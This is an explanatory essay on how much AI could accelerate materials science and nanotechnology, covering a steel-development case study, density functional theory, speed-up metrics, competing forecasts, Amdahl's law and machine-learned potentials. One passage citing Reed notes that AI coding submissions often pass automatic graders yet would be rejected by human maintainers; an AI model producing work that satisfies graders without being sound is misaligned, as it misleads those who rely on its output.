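# Whether AI could speed up nanotechnology and other physical-science research, and what would limit the speed-up

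## What would it mean for AI to speed up physical science?

The physical sciences study matter and look for ways to control it. They include materials science, chemistry, applied physics and nanotechnology, and in all of these fields researchers have to test claims by experiment, for example by making an alloy or a molecule and seeing what it does. In the 1960s and 1970s, a Stanford team built DENDRAL, an early artificial intelligence (AI) program that inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements, as King (2026) recounts in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*. Researchers now have models that predict how a material will behave or suggest new materials, and software that plans experiments for robots to carry out. Many of them expect these tools to make physical science much faster. How much faster depends heavily on which part of the work is timed and what counts as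 a result.

### From idea to use in six steps

A new material typically goes through six steps before it can be sold in a product. Researchers choose a target property, such as strength or conductivity. They propose a structure (which atoms, in what arrangement) that should have that property. They then find a way to make the structure, make it (synthesis), and measure the result (characterisation). Finally, manufacturers produce the material at scale.

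Ferrium M54, a steel that the small American company QuesTek designed for the US Navy, is one example. *Materials Innovation Case Study*, funded by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces its development month by month. In January 2007 QuesTek answered a Navy call for a better and cheaper landing-gear steel. Its engineers listed the properties the steel needed, used computer models and the company's databases to propose compositions, and settled on one by October. Choosing the property and proposing the structure therefore took about nine months.

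Working out how to make the steel, then making and measuring it, took until the end of 2009. QuesTek melted and tested small samples in-house, then ordered a 1,500-pound batch from an outside firm, where it had to wait in line with ordinary orders. Production at scale took six more years. A steelmaker poured three 12-ton batches, and other companies forged, heat-treated and machined the first parts, hook shanks for aircraft that land on carriers. The machinists had practised on a softer version of the steel and had trouble with the actual one. The first production order was complete in December 2015, almost nine years after the work began. Computer models helped in the later years too, for instance when QuesTek planned the casting, but people still had to pour, forge and test the metal.

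Nine years is fairly quick compared with the 10 to 20 years that Scott, Walsh and colleagues (2018), in *Economic Analysis of National Needs for Technology Infrastructure*, give as typical for parts on which an aircraft's safety depends. They also interviewed 121 experts, nearly all from industry, about new materials in general. The experts' average estimates add up to about ten years, with 2.6 for discovery and design, 3.0 for pilot-scale development, 2.0 for production trials, and 2.5 for fitting the material into its first commercial product. Chemicals took only about five years in all. Roughly ten projects start for every one that reaches a product, and a year of production trials costs about sixteen times as much as a year of discovery and design, so late failures are very expensive. These figures are experts' judgements from before the current generation of AI and are only a rough guide.

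The stages that the interviewees timed don't line up neatly with the six steps. A project makes and measures coin-sized samples during the design stage, then makes and measures again at pilot scale, and a bad measurement can send researchers back to proposing structures. Some things are also much harder to make than others. Coley (2026), a chemical engineer at MIT, notes in *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories* that many molecules take months or years to synthesise.

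| Step | Kind of work | Typical duration | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a target property | Thinking | Part of 2.6 years of discovery and design | Scott and colleagues |
| Propose a structure | Thinking and calculation | Part of the same 2.6 years | Scott and colleagues |
| Find a way to make it | Thinking, calculation and trial runs | Part of 3.0 years of pilot-scale development | Scott and colleagues |
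| Make it | Handling matter | Months or years for many molecules | Coley |
| Measure it | Handling matter, then calculation | Part of the same 3.0 years of development | Scott and colleagues |
| Produce it at scale | Handling matter | 4.5 years, up to the first commercial product | Scott and colleagues |

### Density functional theory

Much of the calculation involved in proposing a structure uses density functional theory (DFT), the standard approximate method for computing the energy and structure of molecules and solids from quantum mechanics. Electrons bind atoms together, so the energy of a piece of matter, and many of its other properties, can be calculated from how its electrons are arranged. Because electrons repel one another, an exact description has to track all of them at once, with three coordinates for each, which is infeasible beyond a handful of electrons. In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg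 and Walter Kohn proved that the lowest energy depends only on the electron density, which is how thickly the electrons are spread at each point in space. The density needs just three coordinates however many electrons there are. One part of the formula that links density to energy is unknown, so physicists approximate it, which reduces accuracy somewhat. To use DFT, a researcher supplies a trial arrangement of atoms. The program computes the energy and the force on each atom, shifts the atoms slightly in the direction of the forces, and repeats until the forces vanish. The researcher can then compare the energy of the resulting structure with the energies of its rivals. Researchers call a material predicted stable if it could not lower its energy by decomposing into a mixture of known compounds, but they may still be unable to make it.

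### The kinds of AI tool

Prediction models take a structure and return a property. They learn from examples whose answers are already known from measurement or slow calculation. A machine-learned potential, for example, learns from a large set of quantum calculations, then estimates the energy and forces for new arrangements of atoms with a small fraction of the computation. The best-known prediction model in science is AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence; its public database covers more than 200 million proteins. King cautions that such a model works on a problem people have defined, with data people have selected, and that useful predictions do not make it a scientist.

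Generative design models work in the opposite direction. The user specifies a property, and the model produces structures that are likely to have it, much as an image generator produces pictures to fit a caption. These structures are only suggestions, and researchers normally check them with a prediction model or DFT before trying to make them.

Other software chooses experiments. It keeps a statistical estimate of how the result depends on settings such as temperature or the proportions of the ingredients, and of how uncertain that estimate is at each point. It then picks the next experiment where the result looks promising or the uncertainty is large, and updates the estimate with the new result. An automated laboratory, or self-driving laboratory, connects this software to robots that carry out the experiments. King traces the design to Eve, a robot for early-stage drug discovery that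 came out of his own research.

The newest addition is the language-model agent, a large language model (the technology behind chatbots) that can use tools to search the literature, write and run code, start simulations or send instructions to instruments. In August 2026, Washington University in St. Louis described work by the chemist Zhiling Zheng on metal-organic frameworks, porous crystals that can draw water from air. His team trained language models on about 4,000 published modifications to the crystals' organic parts. Agents then used simulations to pick out ten new materials that should harvest water better than the best aluminium-based ones. Zheng points out that most bench chemists care more about making materials than about predicting their structures.

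Prediction and generative models therefore help mainly with proposing a structure. Software that chooses experiments helps researchers find a way to make that structure and decide what to make and measure next. Agents can in principle help with any step that consists of reading, reasoning or calculating, but software needs a robot or a person to handle physical materials.

### Why "how much faster?" has several answers

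Research speed-up is the time a result would have taken without AI, divided by the time it takes with AI. If a new steel would have taken ten years to develop without AI and takes five with it, the speed-up is 2. Once a team has used AI on a project, nobody can observe how long the same project would have taken without it.

Even a baseline for measuring a speed-up is hard to find. In 2011 the US government launched the Materials Genome Initiative, which aimed to take new materials from discovery to use at least twice as fast. NIST's *Quantitative Benchmark for Time to Market (QBTM) for New Materials Innovation* (2016) found no consistent method for timing that process, so it began by defining where each stage starts and ends.

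People therefore tend to count things instead, and different counts can give very different results. Suppose a laboratory proposes 100 candidate materials a year, makes and tests 40 of them, publishes 10 papers, and gets 10 materials into products each decade. It then starts using a generative model and proposes 10,000 candidates a year. With better furnace scheduling, it makes and tests 50. It publishes 20 papers a year, since a good list of predictions can be published as a paper by itself. Over the next decade, 11 of its materials reach products, because the candidates are slightly better but still have to go through the same pilot plant and the same customers' tests. The laboratory could accurately report a 100-fold increase in candidates, a doubling of papers, a 25% increase in experiments, or a 10% increase in finished products.

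Real claims of a speed-up also differ in what they measure. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence in Materials Science and Engineering* credits a single AI study with adding the equivalent of "roughly 800 years" of manual discovery to the catalogue of predicted materials. This figure compares the number of candidate materials a computer predicted with the pace at which people used to find materials.

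*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews two measures based on counts of experiments. The acceleration factor is the number of experiments a reference method, such as random selection, needs to reach a goal, divided by the number the AI-guided method needs. The enhancement factor compares how good the two methods' results are after the same number of experiments. Both measure how well the software chooses experiments, so neither includes the years that come after the laboratory work. Coley would judge a laboratory by how effectively it speeds up learning, with quicker loops and fewer dead ends, rather than by how many experiments it runs a day.

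Paper counts are probably the easiest measure to inflate. King's survey includes a 2024 system that automates computational research from the idea to the finished manuscript, including a simulated peer review. Such a tool can increase the number of papers without anyone doing a physical experiment.

Counting finished products has problems as a measure of research speed. Some major discoveries never become products, or take a very long time to do so. *Next breakthrough material being created now*, an article from UC Santa Barbara, gives the examples of copper oxide superconductors and the buckyball (a football-shaped molecule of 60 carbon atoms). Both discoveries won Nobel Prizes, but neither has led directly to large-scale commercial use. Product counts also lag behind research. If a material takes ten years to reach the market, most of the new materials that arrive in 2026 began as projects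 around 2016, so a flat count today is only weak evidence about today's AI.

The length of the wait also depends on the endpoint chosen. Scott and colleagues measure to the first commercial product. The National Academies cite the lithium-ion battery, which took 20 years to go from a laboratory concept in the mid-1970s to wide adoption in the late 1990s.

A field can also produce more results per decade without completing each one any faster. If a country doubles its number of laboratories, it may get twice as many new materials per decade while each one still takes ten years. Someone waiting for a particular material, such as a better battery electrolyte, gains little unless the extra laboratories are working on it.

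Speeding up a single task also speeds up the whole job by a smaller factor. Kavalsky, Hegde and colleagues (2022), in *By how much can closed-loop frameworks accelerate computational materials discovery?*, timed a computer search for a better catalyst, first with a researcher doing the routine work and then with software doing it. Preparing the input files for a set of DFT calculations took the researcher nine minutes and the software one second. Software sped up other chores by similar factors, and automation also removed about nine hours of waiting for a person to notice that a calculation had stopped. Yet Kavalsky and colleagues estimate that the whole search, which took place entirely on computers, became only about 10 times faster, or 15 to 20 times faster when a learned model replaced most of the DFT.

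The size of the speed-up for the full path depends on what is measured. Scott and colleagues asked experts what better shared data, models and design tools, including machine learning, might achieve. The answers imply a speed-up of about 1.9 times for discovery and design (from 2.6 years to 1.4) but only about 1.5 times for the whole path (from 10.2 years to 6.6). The research cost of each material that reaches a product would fall by 71%, so the same budget would deliver more than three times as many. These figures are one group's hopes for one set of tools, and both "1.5 times faster" and "three times the output per dollar" describe them fairly.

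### The two senses of nanotechnology

Nanotechnology makes the question harder because people use the word for two different things. In common use it covers any work with structures of about 1 to 100 nanometres, a nanometre being a billionth of a metre. This work has already led to commercial products. Carbon nanotubes, which are rolled-up sheets of carbon atoms, are used in bicycle frames, antifouling paints, water filters and wind turbine blades, according to the American Ceramic Society's *Commercialization of carbon nanotubes and their surprisingly long history*. Manufacturers set the conditions, such as the temperature and the catalyst, and the atoms arrange themselves. The six steps and all the ways of measuring a speed-up apply to a nanotube much as they do to a steel.

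The second sense of nanotechnology is molecular manufacturing, also called atomically precise manufacturing. K. Eric Drexler developed this proposal in the 1980s for building products on a large scale with machines that control where each molecular part bonds. The machines would hold reactive molecules and press them together at chosen spots so that chemical bonds form only there, a process called mechanosynthesis. No such manufacturing system exists. Success with nanotubes or nanoparticles is not, by itself, progress towards one, even though that work is also called nanotechnology.

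In terms of the six steps, people have chosen the target and proposed structures for some of the parts, and they can test those proposals by calculation up to a point, but they have no way to make the parts. This also makes it hard to estimate how long the work would take without AI. For a new steel, ten years is a defensible guess. Molecular manufacturing might take thirty years or two hundred, or it might never work, so a forecast that AI will make it "ten times faster" can't be converted into a date until somebody can defend one of those numbers.

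## How much can more intelligence speed up work that also needs experiments?

Even if AI systems could do all the reading, reasoning and calculating in physical science better and much faster than any person, a person or a robot would still have to run the experiments, such as heating a furnace and waiting for the sample. Forecasters who assume AI this capable disagree widely about how much faster research would become, mainly because they disagree about how many experiments better thinking could eliminate and how much it could shorten the rest.

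### Amodei's five limiting factors

The best-known forecast, by Dario Amodei, a former biologist who heads the AI company Anthropic, is about biology. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. It has no body, but it can operate laboratory equipment and tell people which experiments to run. Amodei guesses that it would speed up major biological discoveries at least tenfold, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10.

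He estimates that biology makes roughly one such discovery a year, often a new way of measuring or altering living things, and that together they arguably drive more than half of the field's progress. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests to him that skill matters more than long searching. Many could also have been made earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but they took another 25 years to realize it could be used to edit genes. He argues that if biology is short of talent, adding much more of it should speed up progress a lot.

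Materials science has at least one similar case. Chemists had known magnesium diboride since the 1950s, but nobody reported until 2001 that it becomes a superconductor at about 39 degrees above absolute zero, unusually warm for such a simple compound. Ferrium M54, the steel that QuesTek designed for the US Navy, fits the argument less well. QuesTek had a composition after nine months, but it took another eight years of making, testing and scaling up to complete the first production order of hook shanks, and it is unclear how much of that work a cleverer team could have skipped. Amodei gives no figure for materials. How much of his tenfold speed-up applies to them depends on the five factors that he thinks limit what intelligence can achieve.

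He explicitly applies one of them, the speed of the outside world, to materials science. Cells grow at a fixed speed, and many experiments have to run in sequence because each builds on the last. Atoms in a hot solid can take hours or days to diffuse into a new arrangement. Some delays are logistical. QuesTek's 1,500-pound batch waited in line behind ordinary orders, and more money or better scheduling would have shortened the wait.

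A lack of data can also limit how much more intelligence speeds up research. Particle physicists have many theories and too few accelerator measurements to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that far more intelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Materials researchers can get data more easily, since they can calculate many properties from quantum mechanics and an ordinary sample costs far less than a collision experiment. Data on how to make a material is harder to find, because published papers rarely record failed attempts.

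Amodei uses "intrinsic complexity" to mean that some systems are unpredictable however clever the forecaster. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely extends an accurate forecast by only about ten days. This limit matters less for materials than for living things. The path of a single atom in a liquid is chaotic, but the liquid's density is quite predictable because it is an average over a vast number of atoms. Real samples are harder to predict because their properties also depend on impurities, tiny cracks and the exact history of heating and cooling.

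Constraints from humans, such as the rules for clinical trials, limit medicine the most. A new alloy needs no trials on patients, although an alloy for aircraft has to pass long safety tests. Physical laws apply fully to both fields. AI cannot lower a compound's energy below what nature sets, but it may find a compound that lasts even though a lower-energy form exists. Diamond, for example, lasts despite having slightly higher energy than graphite at ordinary pressure.

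These limits are why Amodei says ten times faster rather than a hundred. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one. These views are compatible because how long a project takes is separate from how many projects can run at once. Suppose a project needs five rounds of experiments that take six months each. It takes two and a half years however good the planning is, so nothing is finished after one year. But a thousand such projects can run side by side, and their combined results could be enormous by the end of a decade.

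Critics who expect more from AI object that Amodei assumes it will stay at roughly the level of the best humans for the whole 5 to 10 years, when it might become far smarter and far more numerous. They argue that such systems could put more thought into a single problem than humanity has in its entire history. The systems might also extract much more information from each experiment, or design robots that run experiments at least ten times faster than humans do by hand. Some critics add that they would build advanced nanotechnology and experiment with that, a claim that is disputed separately. Amodei partly anticipates the objection. He thinks AI will probably help create better AI, but that factors other than intelligence will limit what the extra intelligence can do, and that AI will find ways around many of them only gradually.

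The critics have a point, because saying that "experiments take time" doesn't specify how much time, and Amodei never shows that we are close to his minimum. But the critics haven't made their case either. Even if robots can speed up experiments, people have to build, test and repair the first ones at the old speed. Very capable AI makes it more likely that someone will find a way round each limit, but that doesn't show that a way exists or how long it would take to build.

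### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse say they think it more likely than not that AI able to replace human researchers would bring a century's worth of technological progress in under a decade. Both work at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

Their argument starts from growth rates. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. Each year, AI companies run their models on about 2.5 times as much computing power and need about a tenth as much of it for the same performance, so the amount of thinking that AI can do grows about 25-fold. This growth barely affects total research effort while AI does little research, but once AI contributes as much as all human researchers together, total effort starts to grow at nearly the AI rate. Even in their conservative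 case, in which AI progress has slowed by then, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over a decade.

One estimate is that making a century's worth of progress in a decade would take only about a 600-fold increase in research effort. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. In the past, effort had to grow by about 4% a year just to keep progress steady, which amounts to about a fifty-fold increase over a century. Making the same progress in a tenth of the time takes at least ten times as much effort again, for a total increase of about 500-fold. The true figure is higher if researchers who work in parallel duplicate one another's efforts.

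MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this simple model leaves out experiments, laboratory equipment and pilot plants, and that adding more thought without them would become less and less useful. One of their replies is that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy subjects could supply the century of progress even if particle physics and medicine made none. The forecast could then be right but less relevant to the physical sciences, because a century of progress that came mainly from mathematics would do little to improve batteries.

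Their other replies apply more directly to materials. If experiments were the bottleneck, researchers could devote the equivalent of millions of years of human thought to choosing the most useful ones and analysing the results. They could also reanalyse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. Investors would have strong reasons to pay for more equipment, with people doing the manual work at first and robots later. All this should help, perhaps a great deal in a field where samples are small and cheap. To allow for any remaining slowdown, MacAskill and Moorhouse multiply the required growth in AI effort by ten, to about 10,000-fold, which is still far below ten million. The weakest point in the argument is whether a factor of ten is enough, which depends on how thought and experiments combine.

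### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to matter about as much as electricity did, but they think its effects will arrive slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the process into four stages: new methods, products based on them, early adoption by individuals, and adaptation by organisations and society. A capable model completes only the first stage. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, he and Kapoor argue that people benefit from AI when they deploy it, and that many of its limits lie outside the software, so an AI can't remove them by improving itself. Air traffic control, for instance, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

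This view is very plausible for the later steps between discovering a material and using it. Even if a laboratory made ten times as many promising alloys, aircraft manufacturers would still want to test each one before anyone flew on it. The view is also compatible with much of what Amodei expects, since he is mostly counting discoveries while Narayanan and Kapoor are asking when society feels the effects. They add that neither a disappointing model nor a sudden breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their thesis. Their position is consistent, but it means news about AI capabilities can't be used to test it. A better test would be whether the time from a laboratory result to a product gets shorter.

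Narayanan and Kapoor also make a stronger claim, which does conflict with the other forecasts. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of their essay, explains that they think each round of AI progress has to wait until people have widely deployed the previous one, because AI needs feedback from real use to improve.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, explains more fully why that might be so. He argues that AI models get good at the tasks they can practise, and that for most tasks the available text describes the work without recording how someone did it. He compares this to training a chess program on commentary rather than on games. He adds that an AI confined to a data centre can't fill the gap with simulated practice, because it has no reliable way to tell whether it is improving. Even in software, where checking should be easy, he notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of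 the submissions that automatic graders accept on one widely used test. Reed still thinks superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) is possible, but he expects it to come through slow and expensive use in the real world.

Part of this argument applies very well to materials science. A published recipe for a crystal is a description, and it often leaves out how the chemist ground the powder or noticed that something had gone wrong. But Reed's deepest reason for doubting simulation, that markets consist of people whose preferences nobody knows until they act, applies poorly. Atoms have no preferences, and they follow quantum mechanics, which researchers already know. An AI company could also generate much of the missing practice data by running its own laboratories, without first selling anything to the rest of the economy, though it would still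 need the laboratories and time to use them.

*Lab vs. Life* also raises the possibility that an AI with enough practice at coding and research could acquire general skills that let it master new fields with little feedback. Reed doubts this because he thinks developers can't judge a learning method without trying it on a varied set of real problems. In a laboratory, the disagreement is over a measurable quantity, the number of attempts an AI needs to make a substance it has never made before.

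### What Amdahl's law implies

The simplest way to put numbers on these views comes from computing. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors speeds up only the part of a program that can use them. If AI accelerates a share *p* of a project's time by a factor *s*, and leaves the rest alone, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

In a hypothetical ten-year project, thinking, calculating and writing take six years and experiments take four, so *p* is 0.6. If AI does the thinking ten times faster, those six years shrink to about seven months and the whole project takes 4.6 years, a speed-up of 2.2. If AI does the thinking instantly, the project takes four years, which is only about seven months less, and the speed-up reaches its maximum of 2.5.

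Progress from there has to come out of the four years of experiments. Suppose the AI also chooses experiments so well that the project needs half as many. Experiments now take two years, and the speed-up is 5. If robots and better instruments then make each remaining experiment four times faster, the project takes six months and the speed-up is 20. These gains multiply, so moderate improvements on the experimental side can add up to a large one. (What automated laboratories have achieved so far is a separate matter, and it varies a lot.)

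The formula also makes Amodei's forecast more specific. With instant thinking, a tenfold speed-up of this project requires experiments to take a quarter of their former time. Halving the number of experiments and doubling the speed of each would achieve that, which is reasonable to hope for in many laboratories. A hundredfold speed-up requires experiments to take a fortieth of their former time, or about five weeks instead of four years, which is barely enough for a few rounds of making and measuring a difficult sample.

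The value of *p* is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. In the survey by Scott, Walsh and colleagues, discovery and design take 2.6 of the roughly ten years needed to develop a new material. If AI eliminated that stage and changed nothing else, new materials would arrive only about 1.3 times as fast. AI would also help at other stages, but much of the work there is melting, casting and testing.

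Human judgement can also limit the speed-up. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) models people working with AI agents using a formula of the same form as Amdahl's law, in which the slow part is the judgement that new kinds of problem require. It also notes a counterpoint from the computer scientist John Gustafson, who observed that people with more processors often take on more work instead of finishing the same work sooner. A laboratory with excellent AI might similarly run many more projects, each taking almost as long as before.

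### How well thinking can replace experiments

Amdahl's law treats the amount of experimental work as fixed unless someone changes it by hand. In practice researchers can trade one kind of work for another, for example by thinking for a month to avoid a week in the laboratory. Economists describe such trades with a formula in which *A* is AI effort, *E* is experiments and *Y* is research output:

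*Y* = (*aA*^*r* + *bE*^*r*)^(1/*r*)

The weights *a* and *b* express how much each input matters at the start, and *r* expresses how easily one replaces the other. With *a* = *b* = 0.5 and both inputs starting at 1, output also starts at 1. If *r* is −1, the formula becomes *Y* = 1 / (0.5/*A* + 0.5/*E*). As *A* grows without limit, the first term in the bracket vanishes and *Y* approaches 2. Unlimited AI effort only doubles output. (This is Amdahl's law again, with *p* = 0.5 and *A* in place of *s*.)

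Economists usually convert *r* into the elasticity of substitution, which is 1/(1 − *r*). An elasticity of 2 means that when thinking becomes 1% cheaper relative to experiments, researchers use about 2% more thinking per experiment. If the elasticity is below 1, thinking and experiments are complements, like planes and pilots. A fixed number of experiments then limits output however much thinking is added, which doesn't happen at an elasticity of 1 or above. The table shows what happens when AI effort grows and the number of experiments stays the same.

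| *r* | Elasticity | Output with 100 times the AI effort | Output with 10,000 times the AI effort | Output with unlimited AI effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.25 | 0.8 | 5.3 | 10.9 | 16 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | No ceiling |
| 0.5 | 2 | 30 | 2,550 | No ceiling |

Much of the dispute is about which row is right. Amodei's prediction of a century of progress in a decade will seem absurd to someone who believes the top row and too cautious to someone who believes the bottom row. The second row shows that experiments can be a real bottleneck and still permit a tenfold speed-up.

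In a footnote to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse assume an elasticity of 1, with a weight of 0.7 on thinking and 0.3 on physical inputs. Raising research effort 600-fold without more physical input would then require about 9,300 times as much thinking, close to the 10,000-fold increase they allow. But with the same weights and an elasticity of 0.5, effort could never rise more than 3.3-fold, however much thinking grew. It could rise 600-fold only if the elasticity were above about 0.84 or the number of experiments also grew.

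They take the 0.7 from labour's share of American research spending, and concede that human labour isn't the same as thinking. A technician polishing samples also counts as labour. A more serious problem is that today's spending reflects how much each input matters when both are about as plentiful as now, so we can't use it to predict what a thousandfold increase in only one of them would do.

Many economists lean towards seeing intelligence and experiments as complements. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises several of their models, from Aghion and colleagues in 2017 to recent work by Jones and by Jones and Tonetti. In these models, AI takes over more and more research tasks, but the tasks that are hard to improve still limit progress. This result depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks being below 1, and that elasticity is hard to measure.

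Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well thought and computing can substitute for each other in AI research, where an experiment means running a trial model on many chips. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over those years, so they could see how far the companies shifted from people to computing. Their basic model gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would make the two good substitutes.

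They then counted experiments instead of computing power, because the leading models grew so quickly that an experiment near full size became more expensive even as each calculation became cheaper. This gave an estimate of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra thought is worthless without extra experiments. The two estimates come from the same data but support opposite conclusions.

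The data is also limited. Whitfill and Wu had one press report of how much computing OpenAI used for research in 2024, which was a third of what it used for training. They applied that ratio to every company in every year. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming a constant number of full-size experiments and could make the second estimate badly wrong.

Later theoretical work hasn't resolved this question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that research tasks are complements and leaves the role of computing power for experiments to future research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists computing power for experiments, human labour and data among several possible bottlenecks.

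None of these numbers applies directly to furnaces and microscopes, but the disagreement between the two estimates is relevant to materials research. QuesTek could test small samples in-house fairly cheaply, while a 12-ton batch needed a steelmaker. If small samples reliably predict how the large batch will behave, careful thought and cheap experiments can replace most of the expensive ones, and the elasticity is high. If the large batch keeps behaving unexpectedly, researchers have to have it made, probably more than once. The elasticity will differ between materials and should also depend on the time allowed. Within a year a laboratory has to use its existing instruments, but over ten years AI could help design better ones, which is roughly what Amodei means when he says that intelligence gradually finds ways round its limits.

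### Why a speed-up may fade

Even a large speed-up may not last, because research tends to become less productive as a field matures. The easier discoveries tend to come first, and later ones take larger teams and finer instruments. Nicholas Bloom and co-authors made the best-known case for this decline in 2020. MacAskill and Moorhouse call it the "fishing out" effect and report that, in virtually every field studied, researchers have needed increasing effort to maintain the same rate of progress.

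This makes a one-off gain much less valuable than it looks. Suppose AI made all research in a field ten times more productive overnight and then never improved again, while human effort kept growing by 4% a year. In the simplest version of the Forethought model, where 4% growth had been just enough to keep progress steady, the field would start at ten times its old pace but also use up the accessible discoveries ten times faster. After ten years it would be down to about 2.5 times its old pace, and it would have made about 44 years' worth of progress, instead of the 100 it would have made by keeping its starting pace. Starting at twenty times the old pace would give about 60 years' worth.

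Research effort has to keep growing quickly to sustain the pace of progress. The supply of AI thinking might well grow that fast for a decade or more. But if thinking and experiments are complements, the number of useful experiments has to grow too, which requires more laboratories, instruments, and technicians or robots every year. A young field might avoid this problem for a while because nobody has made its easy discoveries yet, but an old field like steelmaking probably can't.

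## How far can computation replace experiments?

A laboratory can skip an experiment if someone can calculate the result accurately enough. Physicists have known the necessary laws, those of quantum mechanics, for about a century, but for almost every real material they can solve the equations only approximately. How much laboratory work these approximate solutions save depends heavily on the research question.

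### Why exact solutions are out of reach

The central equation, which Erwin Schrödinger published in 1926, gives a wave function, a mathematical object that assigns a number to every possible arrangement of all the electrons. Suppose a computer stores it crudely, with only ten positions in each of the three directions of space. One electron needs 10³, or 1,000, numbers. The ten electrons of a water molecule need 10³⁰. A single iron atom has 26 electrons and needs 10⁷⁸, which is not far below common estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. In this scheme, a computer with a thousand times the memory could handle just one more electron. Cleverer schemes need far less memory, but the computation needed for an exact solution still grows exponentially with the number of electrons.

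Chemists therefore approximate. The coupled-cluster method starts by treating each electron as if it moved in the average field of all the others, then corrects for how pairs and triples of electrons avoid one another. For molecules that the starting point already describes fairly well, the usual version of the method gets energies right to within about 1 kilocalorie per mole, which chemists call chemical accuracy. That is 0.043 electronvolts (eV) per molecule, while breaking a typical chemical bond takes a few eV. The computing time grows with about the seventh power of the molecule's size, so a molecule twice as large takes about 128 times as long.

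The computing time for standard density functional theory (DFT) grows only with the cube of the system's size, so doubling the size multiplies it by eight. DFT is less accurate because physicists have to approximate the unknown part of its formula, called the exchange-correlation functional. Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared popular approximations in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, using a standard set of reaction barriers, the energies atoms need to rearrange. The less demanding functionals were wrong by 0.18 to 0.34 eV on average, and hybrid functionals, which mix in part of a more demanding calculation, by 0.05 to 0.22 eV.

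| Method | Growth of cost with size *N* | Cost of ten times as many atoms | Typical error in a reaction barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | Exponential | Out of reach | None |
| Coupled cluster | *N*⁷ | 10 million times as much | About 0.04 eV for well-behaved molecules |
| Hybrid DFT | *N*⁴ | 10,000 times | 0.05 to 0.22 eV |
| Standard DFT | *N*³ | 1,000 times | 0.18 to 0.34 eV |
| Machine-learned potential | *N* | 10 times | Usually no better than the calculations it learned from |

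### What a small error does to a prediction

An error of 0.1 eV sounds small next to a bond of several eV, but reaction rates depend exponentially on the barrier. The rate is roughly proportional to

e^(−*E*/*kT*)

where *E* is the barrier, *T* the temperature and *k* Boltzmann's constant. At 300 K, about room temperature, *kT* is 0.0259 eV. An error of 0.1 eV in the barrier therefore changes the predicted rate by a factor of e^(0.1/0.0259), or about 48. A reaction that ought to take an hour according to the calculation might really take two days, or 75 seconds. Even an error of 0.043 eV, the usual standard of chemical accuracy, changes the rate about fivefold. An error of 0.34 eV, the average for the worst functional in the comparison by Luise and colleagues, changes it about 500,000-fold.

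This is close to the worst case, though. In a furnace at 1,000 K, the same 0.1 eV changes the rate only about threefold. Errors also partly cancel when a chemist compares two similar reactions, since the functional tends to get both barriers wrong in the same direction. Many other properties don't depend exponentially on energy. DFT usually gives the spacing of atoms in a crystal to within a percent or two, so it can be very useful for predicting the crystal's density even when its estimate of how long a reaction in the crystal will take is nearly useless.

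### How a machine-learned potential works

Even standard DFT is too slow for many problems. Following a few hundred atoms as they move may take hundreds of thousands of separate calculations. A machine-learned potential avoids most of them by learning from a smaller number done in advance:

1. Researchers assemble a set of atomic arrangements, such as crystals at rest, crystals with their atoms shaken out of place, and snapshots of hot liquids.
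2. They run DFT on each arrangement and record the total energy and the force on every atom. This is typically the most expensive step.
3. A neural network takes the surroundings of each atom, usually out to about half a nanometre, and returns that atom's share of the energy. The shares add up to the total energy, and the way the total changes when an atom moves gives the force on that atom.
4. Training software compares these energies and forces with the DFT values, adjusts the network to shrink the differences, and repeats this many times.
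5. The researchers test the finished model on arrangements that they kept out of the training set.

To use the model in a molecular dynamics simulation, a researcher supplies the atoms' starting positions and velocities. The program computes the forces, moves every atom a tiny distance, and computes the forces again. After many steps, the researcher can see, for example, whether the crystal melts or how quickly lithium moves through it.

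*Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (Creed, Rein and colleagues, 2026) reviews the general-purpose versions, which cover many elements at once. A laboratory can adapt one to its own material with as few as 10 to 100 new DFT calculations. Some work surprisingly far from their training data. MACE-MP-0 was trained mostly on crystals whose atoms were near their resting positions, yet it produced stable simulations of liquids and of interfaces between materials.

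### Where the potentials fail

A potential that copied DFT perfectly would also copy its errors, so if the DFT in the training set put an energy barrier 0.3 eV too low, the model would too. Most large collections of calculations on solids use a functional called PBE, which Creed and colleagues describe as adequate for many properties of perfect crystals but weak on defects and vibrations. Defects matter in practice because they largely determine how a metal bends and how ions move through a battery.

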